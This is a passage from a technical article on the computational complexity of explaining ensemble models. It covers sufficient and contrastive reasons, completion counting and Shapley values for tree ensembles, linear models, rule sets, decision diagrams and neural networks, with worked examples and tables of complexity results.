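Based on these results, Bassan and colleagues recommend fewer but deeper trees over many shallow ones. The table below tests this recommendation with 1,024 leaves divided equally among the trees. The last column counts combinations of opposing leaves from just enough trees to change the output from 1 to 0, with ties counting as 1.

| Trees | Leaves per tree | Merged leaves, at most | Opposing combinations, at most |
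|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 6.7 × 10^7 |
| 8 | 128 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^12 |
| 16 | 64 | 7.9 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^20 |

At a billion steps a second, going through the merged leaves of eight trees takes more than two years, while going through the opposing combinations takes about half an hour. For sixteen trees, the opposing combinations take more than 6,000 years. The advice is therefore sound for these two methods, although the faster method raises the practical limit from about four trees to about eight.

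The first exception is an ensemble with few features, where the number of trees matters much less. A merged tree without contradictory paths can't have more leaves than there are possible inputs, so with 20 yes/no features it has at most 1,048,576 leaves however many trees there are. The second exception is when the 1,024 leaves are divided as finely as possible, into 512 trees with two leaves each. Each of these trees tests a single feature, so the sorting method answers CSR, MCR and MSR almost immediately. As the trees get shallower, the running time therefore rises but then falls sharply when they reach depth one.

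A comparison at equal total size also relies on a few deep trees being able to compute the same function as many shallow ones, which isn't always possible. For example, a majority vote among 21 trees that each test a different feature has 42 leaves in total. A single tree that computes the same vote can stop only once eleven features have the same value, so it needs 705,432 leaves, whatever order it tests the features in. In such cases, replacing many shallow trees with one deep tree of similar size would change the model's decisions, perhaps for the worse.

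The effect on accuracy depends on how the trees are trained. Bassan and colleagues base their advice on computation alone, but note that people use ensembles because combining models improves accuracy and reduces variance. For trees trained separately and averaged, a standard formula shows how much the variance falls as trees are added. If each tree's score has variance v and any two scores have correlation r, the average of k scores has variance rv + (1 − r)v/k. Adding trees reduces only the second term. With r = 0.3, the variance falls from v for one tree to 0.65v for two, 0.39v for eight and 0.31v for a hundred.

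By this measure, eight trees provide most of the benefit of a hundred, but two provide only about half. The formula holds each tree's variance constant, but deeper trees usually vary more between training samples, so it may overestimate how well small ensembles of deep trees perform. It also doesn't apply to boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones and trees are usually shallow. Anyone following the advice would have to train both kinds of ensemble and compare their accuracy on held-out data.

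Using fewer trees may also do little to make explanations easier to read. A single tree with 512 leaves can consist of one long path that tests 511 features and outputs 1 only when all of them are 1. On the all-ones input, a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason immediately, but that reason contains all 511 features.

A sufficient reason is easy to find even for a large forest, but removing its unnecessary features is hard. To find one, we can take a majority of the trees, each voting for the current output, and fix every feature tested on x's paths through them. Those trees then can't change their votes, so the output can't change either. For 101 trees of depth seven, this takes 51 paths and gives a sufficient reason with at most 357 features.

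## Counting completions and Shapley values

Answering CSR only requires knowing whether any setting of the free features changes the output. CC and SHAP depend on how many settings do, which can be much harder to compute.

### The Shapley value of a feature

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a payoff among the members of a team. In SHAP, the features are the team, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output on the input x and its average output. For feature i out of n, the Shapley value is

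φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not contain i. The value function v(S) is the conditional expectation E[f(z) | z_S = x_S], which is the average output over inputs z that agree with x on S. The factor in square brackets is the probability that, in a random order of all the features, exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the expected output when i joins the features ahead of it.

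The averages depend on how the inputs are distributed. Bassan and colleagues assume that the features are independent, so feature i is 1 with some probability p(i) whatever the other features are. If every p(i) is 1/2, v(S) is the completion share of S when f(x) is 1, and one minus that share when f(x) is 0.

Suppose a rule outputs 1 when 2a + b + c is at least 2, and we want to explain its output on the all-ones input with uniform features. Five of the eight inputs give 1, so v is 5/8 when no feature is held. It rises to 3/4 if we hold only b or only c, and to 1 if we hold a or hold both b and c. When a comes first in the order, it adds 3/8. When it comes second, it adds 1/4, and when it comes last, it adds nothing. Each position is equally likely, so a's Shapley value is 5/24. The same calculation gives 2/24 for each of b and c.

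### From Shapley values to counts and back

Whatever order the features are added in, their contributions take the expected output from v(∅) to f(x), so the Shapley values add up to f(x) − v(∅). With uniform features, we can therefore use the Shapley values to count the inputs with output 1, which number 2^n · (f(x) − Σφᵢ). In the example, this is 8 · (1 − 9/24) = 5. Bassan and colleagues also print a version with the factor 2^n in the wrong place, which would give −2 here, but their proof for linear models uses the correct one. To find the completion share of a set S, we fix the features in S and count over the rest.

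The conversion also works in the other direction. *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) cites a theorem from *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) that computing Shapley values is polynomially equivalent to computing the model's expected output. For independent features, we can derive this direction by giving each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. If feature i arrives at time q, each other feature has already arrived with probability q, in which case it takes its value from x, and otherwise it is still random. The other features remain independent, and only their probabilities change.

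Let D(q) be the expected output with feature i at its present value, minus the expected output with i at the other value. The Shapley value of i is the average of D(q) over all q from 0 to 1, multiplied by the probability that i takes the other value. D is a polynomial in q of degree at most n − 1, so its values at n different choices of q determine its average. Computing one Shapley value therefore requires 2n expected outputs.

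For feature a in the example, the output is always 1 when a is 1. When a is 0, the output is 1 only when b and c are both 1, which has probability ((1 + q)/2)². The average of 1 − ((1 + q)/2)² over q is 5/12, and half of that is 5/24, as before.

### Results by model

For a single decision tree, both queries take polynomial time. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the expected output is the sum of these leaf probabilities over the leaves labelled 1. Huang and Marques-Silva also give a direct algorithm that avoids solving a system of equations and handles more than two classes, provided no path tests a feature twice.

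For a single linear model, CC amounts to counting the sets of numbers whose sum reaches a threshold. This is the counting version of the knapsack problem, and it is #P-complete. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) uses the same problem to prove SHAP hard for some ranking functions, again through expected outputs.

Even deciding whether a Shapley value is zero can be hard. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) uses the coNP-complete dummy-player problem, which is to decide whether a given voter in a weighted vote is a dummy, meaning one who can never change the result. The paper applies this problem to neural networks, but a weighted vote is itself a linear model. If all weights are positive and all features are 1 in the input, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is a dummy.

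As with CSR for several linear models, the hardness depends on large weights. When the weights are small whole numbers, we can compute CC from a table that records the probability of each running sum. Bassan and colleagues extend this table to SHAP by also recording how many features agree with x. For 100 features and 8-bit weights, one Shapley value takes about 2.6 × 10^8 steps, or a quarter of a second at a billion steps a second. Their printed algorithm gives wrong totals because it subtracts two table entries with different thresholds. Keeping a separate entry for each exact number of agreeing features fixes this.

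Both queries can remain hard with small weights if the number of linear members can grow. Bassan and colleagues show that they are #P-hard for ensembles of constant-size members. Two features per member are enough for hardness, because the ensemble in the Vertex Cover construction outputs 0 exactly when the chosen vertices touch every edge, and counting such sets of vertices is #P-complete.

If each member tests only one yes/no feature, a majority vote is a linear model whose weights are at most the number of members, so both queries take polynomial time with the table. Voting weights can be much larger in a boosted ensemble of one-test trees, so computing the Shapley values of its class is #P-hard in the worst case, although finding a smallest sufficient reason is still easy.

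Merging k decision trees into one tree puts both queries in XP. In the three-tree example of the previous section, three of the six leaves with output 0 have probability 1/8 each and the other three have 1/16 each. These probabilities sum to 9/16, so the completion share of the empty set at the all-ones input is 7/16.

Bassan and colleagues prove that CC is #W[1]-complete in the number of trees. In the reduction from Multicoloured Clique, each input with output 1 corresponds to exactly one clique, so counting these inputs counts the cliques. They also prove that SHAP is #W[1]-hard and in XP, and that it is #W[1]-complete when the features are uniform. If the number of leaves per tree is constant, both queries are FPT in the number of trees.

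Checking only opposing leaves roughly halves the exponent for CSR and MCR, but this shortcut does not carry over directly to counting. With three trees, an input on which all three vote the other way belongs to three different pairs of leaves, so it would be counted three times. To correct for this, we have to go through the combinations of three leaves. Computing a single Shapley value for three trees with 5,000 leaves each and 100 features can take 200 passes through the merged tree, or about seven hours at a billion steps a second.

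| Model | CC | SHAP for the class |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | P | P |
| One linear model | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| One linear model, small weights | P | P |
| k decision trees | #W[1]-complete | #W[1]-hard, in XP |
| k linear models | para-#P-complete, from one model | para-#P-hard, from one model |
| Many members of constant size | para-#P-complete | para-#P-hard |

Bassan and colleagues list SHAP for k linear models as para-#P-complete in their summary table, but their proposition states only hardness. A Shapley value can be negative or a fraction, so it isn't itself a count.

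### What TreeSHAP explains

TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time for ensembles with hundreds of trees. This does not contradict the hardness results, because TreeSHAP explains the sum of the trees' scores, whereas those results are about the class that the ensemble outputs.

Shapley values are additive, so if a model's output is the sum of several trees' outputs, a feature's Shapley value for the model is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees. TreeSHAP can therefore process one tree at a time, and its running time grows linearly with the number of trees. For 500 trees with 100 leaves each, it processes 50,000 leaves. This approach doesn't extend to the predicted class, which depends on whether the sum reaches a threshold, because thresholding is not additive. Explaining the class by merging the trees into one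 might require going through 10^1000 combinations of leaves.

Huang and Marques-Silva trace the confusion to several papers that claimed Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for random forests in general. The proof relies on the expectation of a sum being the sum of the expectations, so it covers regression but not voting. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that computing Shapley values for forests that vote is #P-hard. They use the earlier construction that turns a formula into a vote, but adapt it to an AND of clauses by adding trees that always vote 0 rather than trees that always vote 1. The number of solutions to the formula can then be computed from the Shapley values.

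The example with weights 2, 1 and 1 can be written as an ensemble of three one-test trees with those scores. On the all-ones input, the Shapley values of the summed score are 1 for a and 1/2 each for b and c, because setting a feature to 1 raises the average score by half its weight. The choice of threshold changes the Shapley values of the predicted class but not those of the summed score.

| Threshold | a | b | c |
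|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| 2 | 5/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |
| 3 | 11/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |
| 4 | 7/24 | 7/24 | 7/24 |

At a threshold of 4, the rule outputs 1 only if all three features are 1, so they share the credit equally, although a still counts twice as much as b or c in the score. If a's weight and the threshold were both 3, the class would depend on a alone, but b and c would still have score values of 1/2.

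The ranking can also differ when every tree has one vote. In the three-tree example, the trees compute "a and b", "b or c" and "c and d". At the all-ones input, the Shapley values of the vote total are 3/8 for a and d and 1/2 for b and c. The majority is 1 exactly when a and b are both 1 or c and d are both 1, so all four features play the same role in determining the class, and each has a Shapley value of 9/64 for the class. Someone who used the vote-total values to explain the decision would wrongly conclude that b and c mattered more.

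It can still be better to explain the score, for example when a bank uses it to set an interest rate. When the bank refuses an application, the applicant wants the class explained, and score values describe the class only indirectly.

Papers use the term "soft voting" differently. Marzouk and colleagues report that SHAP is easier to compute for soft voting than for hard voting, and by soft voting they mean the summed score itself. Bassan and colleagues use the term for an average of probabilities that the ensemble then compares with a threshold, and the threshold makes the problem hard again.

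A third kind of Shapley value for ensembles is assigned to the members instead of the features. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) computes these values exactly. Every member's vote is known for a given input, so the calculation only has to count votes, without going through settings of free features.

### Other value functions and distributions

Real features are rarely independent, so the choice of value function matters. Marzouk and colleagues compare three versions of SHAP that differ in this choice. Conditional SHAP uses the conditional expectation above. Interventional SHAP also holds the features in S at their values in x, but draws the other features from their joint distribution without conditioning on those values. Baseline SHAP takes the other features from one fixed reference input. The conditional and interventional versions agree when the features are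 independent.

For example, suppose two features a and b are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and the model outputs a. At a = b = 1, conditional SHAP gives 1/4 to each feature, because knowing b reveals a. Interventional SHAP gives 1/2 to a and nothing to b. An exact conditional value can therefore give credit to a feature the model ignores. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, object more generally to Shapley values in explainable AI, calling their adoption a prime example of "provable lack of rigor".

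*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (2024) notes that TreeSHAP was introduced as an exact algorithm for the original SHAP score, but later work identified it as computing the interventional version.

Marzouk and colleagues report the following results for tree ensembles. "Dataset" means that inputs come from a finite list of cases. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences each feature. Independent features and datasets are both special cases of hidden Markov models.

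| Value function | Distribution | Summed score | Voted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One reference input | P | NP-hard |
| Interventional | Independent features | P | #P-hard |
| Interventional | Dataset | P | NP-hard |
| Interventional | Hidden Markov model | P | #P-hard |
| Conditional | Independent features | P | #P-hard |
| Conditional | Dataset | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Conditional | Hidden Markov model | #P-hard | #P-hard |

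The results for the summed score also hold for a single tree. We can merge a fixed number of trees into one, so wherever the problem is in P for the summed score, it is in XP for the voted class, with the number of trees as the parameter.

The first row shows that voting is hard to explain even without averaging over inputs. The proof turns a 3SAT formula into a vote as the random forest proof above does, except that the tree for each clause also requires an extra feature to be 1. The input is all ones and the reference input is all zeros, so the sets S run through every assignment of the variables. The extra feature's baseline value is positive exactly when the formula has a solution. Each tree tests at most four features, so the problem stays hard even when the trees are small.

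Newer work looks for faster ways to compute Shapley values for the summed score. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) studies product games, in which each held feature multiplies the value by a fixed factor, and lets the user choose the largest acceptable error for every feature. When features are independent, each leaf of a tree is a product game, up to a constant, because the probability of reaching it is a product over the features on its path. The summed score of an ensemble is therefore a sum of product games, one per leaf.

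### What sampling can and cannot guarantee

Calculating a Shapley value directly from the definition takes 2^n evaluations of v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, people usually estimate the values from samples unless there is a special structure to exploit.

The simplest method for estimating the Shapley value of feature i draws a random order of the features and a random input z. It sets the features before i to their values in x, takes the later ones from z, and runs the model twice, once with i from x and once with i from z. The average difference between the two outputs approaches the Shapley value over many draws. If the model outputs a class of 0 or 1, each difference is −1, 0 or 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality about 74,000 draws give an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how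 many features or members there are. An error of at most 0.001 takes a hundred times as many draws.

The guarantee applies to interventional SHAP, and so to any value function that agrees with it. For conditional SHAP with dependent features, we would have to draw z from the inputs that agree with x on S, which can be hard. Marzouk and colleagues describe KernelSHAP, a widely used sampling-based approximation method, as lacking formal guarantees.

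The same method can estimate completion shares to within 0.01 using about 18,000 random completions. But sampling can't confirm that a set is a sufficient reason, because that requires a share of exactly 1. If 3,000 random completions all keep the output, we can be 95% confident that the share is at least 0.999.

An error of 0.01 is also too large when values are very small. Suppose the 3SAT formula in the construction above has 50 variables and a single solution, in which 25 of them are true. The extra feature's baseline value is then about 1.6 × 10^−16. Sampling would almost certainly return 0, which is within 0.01 of the true value but wrongly implies that the feature doesn't matter. A polynomial-time sampler that could reliably distinguish such values from zero would solve NP-complete problems. For the same reason, sampling can't reliably rank features whose values are very close.

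A fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme achieves any chosen relative error, such as 1% of the true value, with high probability, in time polynomial in the input size and in one over the error. Such a scheme exists for counting the solutions of a DNF formula, but Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) prove that, under widely believed assumptions, none exists for the formula's Shapley values, even if the formula contains no negations. This result applies to ensembles too, because a voting ensemble can represent any DNF formula.

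Shapley values are hard to approximate partly because they are made up of differences between averages. If two averages are 0.500001 and 0.5, estimating each to within 1% does not show which is larger. Linear models have the same problem, even though there are approximation schemes for counting knapsack solutions, because a Shapley value with a small relative error would reveal whether a feature is a dummy.

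*Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable lower and upper bounds on the exact Shapley values for neural networks, as an alternative to sampling. If a feature's lower bound is above zero, its Shapley value must be positive. However, exact computation is #P-hard, so under the usual assumptions no polynomial-time method can always make the two bounds meet.

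## Rule sets, short explanations and combined parameters

CSR takes polynomial time for a single decision tree or linear model. It is already coNP-hard for a single model made of if-then rules, although people often consider such models easy to read.

A rule consists of conditions, such as "x is 1 and y is 0", and it applies to an input that meets all of them. A decision set is a collection of rules with a default class. It outputs the default class if no rule applies and the other class if at least one does. In a decision list, the rules have an order and each has its own class. The first rule that applies determines the output, and the last rule has no conditions, so it catches everything that is left. Ordyniak and colleagues give this example of a decision list:

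1. If x = 1 and y = 1, output 0.
2. Otherwise, if x = 0 and z = 0, output 1.
3. Otherwise, if y = 0 and z = 1, output 0.
4. Otherwise, output 1.

For the input x = 0, y = 0, z = 1, the third rule applies and the output is 0. The smallest sufficient reason is {y, z}, and changing either y or z alone flips the output.

### One rule set is enough

A decision set with default class 0 outputs 1 exactly when at least one of its rules applies, so a single set can represent the OR formulas from the earlier hardness proof without a vote among many members. Ordyniak and colleagues conclude that CSR is coNP-hard for one decision set or list, even if no rule has more than three conditions. Because CSR is already hard with one member, it is para-coNP-hard when parameterised by the number of members.

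Finding an input with the opposite output becomes hard once rules can have three conditions. We can take each rule of the opposite class in turn and look for an input that satisfies it but no earlier rule. If rules have at most two conditions, each of these searches is again a 2-SAT problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

A reduction from Hitting Set shows that MCR is NP-hard for a single decision set. Suppose the rules are "a and b", "b and c" and "a and c", the default class is 0, and every feature of the input is 1. To flip the output from 1 to 0, we must set at least one feature in every rule to 0, so the smallest change is the smallest set of features that hits every rule, which here has size two. The reduction keeps the budget the same, so MCR is also W[2]-hard with the budget as the parameter.

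MSR is Sigma-2-hard for a single decision set. The alarm model from the proof for small members outputs 1 when all alarms are off or when some alarm is on but blocked. We can write this model as a decision set with one long rule for "all alarms are off" and a rule of at most four conditions for each way of blocking an alarm.

Trees avoid these difficulties because every input follows exactly one path, whereas several rules can apply to the same input. However, a tree equivalent to a rule set can be much larger. For example, suppose a rule set has 20 rules that each require two features to be 1, with no feature in more than one rule. There are 2^20 inputs in which each rule has exactly one feature at 0. In an equivalent tree, a path to output 0 must test a 0 from every rule, so only one of these inputs can follow it. The tree therefore needs at least 1,048,576 leaves with output 0. Ordyniak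 and colleagues find trees easier to explain than rule sets, but they measure running time against the size of the model, and a tree for the same decisions may be far larger.

### Limiting the size of the explanation

People usually want short explanations, so the size budget k is a natural parameter. MCR has an XP algorithm in k for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks and ensembles of any kind. We try every set of at most k features, change all the features in the set, and run the model. For yes/no features, one changed input per set is enough, since every feature in a smallest contrastive reason has to change.

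The following times assume a million model runs per second.

| Number of features | Up to 3 changes | Up to 5 changes | Up to 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 seconds | 79 seconds | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 3 minutes | 3 months | 8 billion years |

If each feature has v possible values, a set of k features requires up to (v − 1)^k runs instead of one.

For decision lists with short rules, Ordyniak and colleagues replace this search with a much faster one. The algorithm picks a target rule of the opposite class and makes the changes needed to meet its conditions. If an earlier rule still applies, the algorithm breaks it by changing one of that rule's features, excluding those already changed and those in the target rule. It tries each option and continues until no earlier rule applies or the budget of k changes runs out. If rules have at most a conditions, each target leads to at most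 a^k sequences of choices.

In the example list, suppose the target is the last rule. The third rule currently applies, so we must change y or z. Changing y makes the last rule apply, so one change is enough. Changing z makes the second rule apply, and we would then have to change x as well.

With three conditions per rule and a budget of ten, there are at most 59,049 sequences per target, compared with about 2 × 10^13 sets of ten features chosen from 100. MCR for one list is therefore FPT in the budget plus the size of the largest rule. Neither parameter is enough alone, because MCR is W[2]-hard in the budget and NP-hard for rules with two conditions.

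For an ensemble of lists, the algorithm first has to choose a target rule in each member, which multiplies the time by m^s for s members with m rules each. The result therefore still holds when the number of members is constant. It doesn't extend to a growing number of members, even as a third parameter, since MCR is then W[1]-hard. (The printed corollary for ensembles names the number of rules instead of their size, but the lemma behind it and the table of results use the size.)

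A small budget does not help in the same way with sufficient reasons. With a budget of zero, MSR is the problem of deciding whether the model gives the same output on every input. This is coNP-hard for one decision set, for two linear models and for many small trees, so MSR parameterised by the budget is para-coNP-hard for all three.

The problem is still hard with a budget of one, even when we know that the model isn't constant, as we would expect of a model trained on inputs with different outputs. To show this, we can start with a decision set that outputs 1 on the given input and add the condition "s is 1" to every rule, where s is a new feature that is 1 in the input. The new model outputs 0 whenever s is 0, so it isn't constant, and only {s} can be a sufficient reason of size one. {s} is sufficient exactly when the original model always outputs 1.

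The two queries differ because a small budget limits the number of sets to try, but not the number of settings to check for each set when the query is for a sufficient reason.

MSR is in XP with the budget as the parameter if CSR takes polynomial time, as it does for one tree. We can merge a fixed number of trees into one and then try every set within the budget. MSR is therefore in XP for the number of trees plus the budget, although it is para-NP-hard for the number of trees alone. MSR is probably not FPT for the combined parameter, because it is coW[1]-hard in the number of trees even with a budget of zero.

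### Few members with few rules

Limiting the number of rules per member doesn't help when there can be many members, because the clique construction needs at most one rule per member besides the default, and that rule has at most two conditions. But if we limit both the number of members and the number of rules per member, MSR and MCR become FPT. The rules can be of any length, so the ensemble may still use thousands of features.

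This works because the set of rules an input breaks determines every member's vote. A rule is broken as soon as one of its conditions fails. An ensemble with R rules in total has at most 2^R sets of broken rules, so we can go through the features one at a time and record which sets are possible so far. For each set, we also store the number of settings that lead to it and the fewest changes from the given input needed to reach it.

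For the example list, the final table is as follows. The last rule has no conditions, so an input can't break it.

| Broken rules | Rule that decides | Output | Settings | Fewest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The current output is 0, and one change is enough to make it 1. Four of the eight settings keep the output, so the completion share of the empty set is 1/2. To answer CSR or CC for another set, we fill in the table again with that set's features held fixed. Replacing the numbers of settings with probabilities gives expected outputs, from which we can compute Shapley values.

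Filling in the table takes about 2n · 2^R steps for n features and R rules. With 100 features and a billion steps per second, this takes a fifth of a second for 20 rules, less than four minutes for 30, and two and a half days for 40.

For MSR, we also have to choose which features to hold fixed. We can group features that appear in the same way in every rule. Each rule can require a feature to be 1, require it to be 0 or not mention it, so there are at most 3^R groups. The rules depend only on whether the features in each group are all 0, all 1 or mixed. If a group has both values in the input, a smallest sufficient reason needs at most one feature of each value. If all its features have the same value, the reason includes none, one or all of them. This gives at most four options per group, so there are at most 4^(3^R) sets to check.

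This number doesn't depend on the number of features, so MSR is FPT, but it grows extremely fast with the number of rules. If we leave out features that no rule mentions, two rules give at most 65,536 sets, while three can give about 4.5 × 10^15. An actual model may have far fewer groups, since each group needs at least one feature.

The following table summarises the results for decision sets and lists.

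| Parameter | MSR | MCR |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | para-Sigma-2-hard, from one | para-NP-hard, from one |
| Size of the largest rule, one member | para-coNP-hard | para-NP-hard |
| Budget | para-coNP-hard, from zero | W[2]-hard, in XP |
| Budget plus size of the largest rule, one member | para-coNP-hard | FPT |
| Number of members plus rules per member | FPT | FPT |

### Trees with few leaves of one class

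We can write a decision tree as a decision set by turning each leaf of one class into a rule and making the other class the default. To keep the number of rules small, we use the class with fewer leaves for the rules. MSR and MCR for ensembles of trees are therefore FPT in the number of trees plus the maximum number of rules needed for any one tree.

Bassan and colleagues' positive result for CC and SHAP requires each tree to have a constant number of leaves, counting both classes. A binary tree with m leaves has only m − 1 tests, so a few such trees together test few features. Limiting only the number of leaves in the rarer class also allows some very large trees. For example, the tree described earlier with 511 tests along one path has only one leaf with output 1. Merging ten such trees could produce about 10^27 leaves, but they count as ten rules in the table of broken rules, which takes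 only about ten million steps to fill in even with 5,110 different features.

Trees with many branches don't benefit much. If the two leaves below a test have the same class, we can remove the test, so every remaining test with two leaves below it has one leaf of each class. A full tree of depth six therefore has 32 leaves of each class. Ten such trees have 320 leaves of the rarer class, and a table with up to 2^320 entries is too large to compute.

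### The theorem on circuits

Ordyniak and colleagues derive these FPT results for MSR and MCR from a general theorem about Boolean circuits. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, their circuits can contain majority gates, which output 1 when at least a given number of their inputs are 1. If the number of majority gates is constant, finding a smallest sufficient or contrastive reason is FPT in the rank-width of the circuit.

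Rank-width measures how complicated a graph's connections are when we repeatedly split the graph in two. It is small if only a few different patterns of connection cross each split. Trees have small rank-width. Complete graphs, in which every two vertices share an edge, also have small rank-width because all their vertices are connected in the same way.

The proof expresses each query as a logical formula about sets of gates. One part of the formula is true when a set contains exactly the gates that output 1 for some input. Another is true when the circuit's output stays the same for every input that agrees with the given one on S. Ordinary formulas of this kind can't express counting, so the proof uses an extended logic that can also express that a set has at least m elements. Bergougnoux, Dreier and Jaffke had already proved that the smallest S satisfying such a formula can be found in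 FPT time, with rank-width plus formula length as the parameter. Each majority gate adds a part to the formula, so the number of majority gates must be constant, and a voting ensemble needs only one.

If an ensemble of trees has L leaves of the rarer class in total, its circuit has rank-width at most 3 · 2^L. Removing the L gates for these leaves turns the circuit into a tree, and putting each gate back adds at most one to the treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. The bound follows because rank-width is at most exponential in treewidth. For decision sets and lists with R rules in total, the bound is 3 · 2^(3R).

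The theorem covers many kinds of model but doesn't provide a practical algorithm, because the running time can grow very quickly with rank-width. Even for five trees with two leaves of the rarer class each, the bound on rank-width is 3,072.

### Allowing some exceptions

In *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026) look for the smallest set of features whose completion share is at least a chosen level. In the example list, holding only z at 1 keeps the output in three of four settings, so one feature is enough at a level of 3/4, whereas a strict sufficient reason needs two. They also consider a version that limits the number of exceptions instead of their share.

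The circuit theorem doesn't cover these problems, because its formulas can count gates but not settings of the free features. The method in the 2026 paper counts these settings directly and groups features by how they appear in the rules. The paper reports that both versions are FPT in the number of rules for a single decision set or list, and in the number of leaves labelled with the rarer class for a single decision tree. It leaves the question open for ensembles.

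One step in the printed proof has a gap. The step exchanges held features between two groups and relies on the claim that at least one direction of exchange never lowers the count. That claim can fail when both groups contribute negative amounts to the formula for the count. The gap is easy to close for trees and decision sets, but decision lists seem to need a further argument.

The paper gives explicit running times that improve on those from the circuit theorem. For one tree with k leaves of the rarer class and n features, the bound is proportional to 6^k · 3^(k²) · 4^(3^k) · k · n. With 100 features, this expression is about 1.5 × 10^11 for k = 2 and 2.3 × 10^25 for k = 3.

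### Decision diagrams

An ordered binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that different branches can lead to the same node and every path tests the features in the same order. Its width is the largest number of nodes on one level. Ordyniak and colleagues announced that a second part of their extended paper will cover decision diagrams, and their 2024 conference paper already contains results on them.

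For one diagram, the results are similar to those for one tree. MCR and finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason take polynomial time, and MSR is NP-hard. For ensembles whose diagrams all test the features in the same order, MCR and finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason are in XP parameterised by the number of diagrams, and MCR and MSR are FPT in the number of diagrams plus their width. If the orders can differ, the queries remain hard even when the number of diagrams and their width are constant.

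When all the diagrams test features in the same order, we can go through them together, one feature at a time. With k diagrams of width w, we track at most w^k combinations of nodes on each level, so three diagrams of width ten give at most 1,000. This doesn't work when the orders differ, because the diagrams then test different features at the same level. We can merge a fixed number of decision trees whether or not they share an order.

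## Neural networks and the circuits inside them

Merging decision trees multiplies their numbers of leaves, but merging neural networks only adds their sizes. A vote among neural networks is also a neural network, so voting cannot move an explanation query into a harder complexity class.

### Writing the vote as a layer

The networks in these results pass yes/no features through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, sums them, and adds a constant called the bias. It outputs the result if positive and 0 otherwise, a function known as ReLU. The last neuron instead outputs 1 if its result, called the score, is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

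To merge several networks, we can place them side by side on the same inputs and lengthen the shorter ones with neurons that copy values from one layer to the next. Only the output neuron may use a step function, so we have to compute each member's vote with ReLU neurons. If a score s is always a whole number, ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) is 1 when s is at least 0 and 0 when s is negative. A new output neuron adds up these differences and checks whether there are enough votes. This also works with fractional weights, because multiplying a score by all the denominators in its network makes it whole, and the product of the denominators has no more digits than the denominators have together.

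Three networks of equal depth with 1,000 neurons each, not counting the inputs, can be merged into one network with 3,004 neurons and one extra layer. But merging three trees with 1,000 leaves each can produce a tree with a billion leaves.

Bassan and colleagues call a class of models closed under ensemble construction if a polynomial-time algorithm can turn any ensemble of its members into an equivalent single model of the class. They state that linear models and decision trees lack this property if P ≠ NP. The earlier examples show this without assuming P ≠ NP. An under-model and an over-model together vote yes on both sides of a target, which a single linear model generally can't do, and a tree that computes a majority vote among one-test trees needs exponentially many leaves.

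Every query that is complete for NP, coNP, Sigma-2 or #P on a single neural network is complete for the same class on an ensemble of neural networks. The para-hardness noted earlier, which holds even for an ensemble with one member, comes from the networks themselves rather than from the vote.

The running time can still differ greatly. A method that takes 2^m steps on a network with m neurons takes about 2^(10m) steps on an ensemble of ten such networks that vote.

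### Two hidden neurons are enough

Networks are hard to explain because they can compute logical formulas. Barceló and colleagues build NOT as ReLU(1 − x) and an AND of n values as ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)), then build OR from these two. CC therefore stays #P-complete for networks even when all weights are small, which is not true for a single linear model. Under standard assumptions, it also has no approximation scheme, because an estimate within 1% of the true count would be enough to decide whether a formula has a solution.

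These proofs use a neuron for every gate, but explanation queries can be hard even for a tiny network if its weights are large. In the Subset Sum construction for two linear models, the ensemble outputs 1 unless the chosen numbers add up to exactly T. A network can compute the same function with two hidden neurons, ReLU(total − T) and ReLU(T − total), where total is the sum of the chosen numbers. The two neurons' values add up to the distance between total and T, and the output neuron outputs 1 if this distance is at least 1. CSR is therefore coNP-hard and MCR is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer of two neurons.

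*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that MSR is NP-hard and W[1]-hard for networks with one hidden layer. A stronger result follows from the vote among three linear models, which outputs 1 exactly when the total misses the target and at least m features from the list A are 1. If g is the number of those features that are 1, a third hidden neuron can compute ReLU(m − g) and enter the output with a negative weight whose magnitude exceeds any possible distance from the target. MSR is therefore Sigma-2-hard for networks with three hidden neurons.

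As with linear models, the hardness depends on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers and the network has one hidden layer, the table of running sums solves CSR and MCR in polynomial time for any fixed number of hidden neurons.

### Shallow and deep networks

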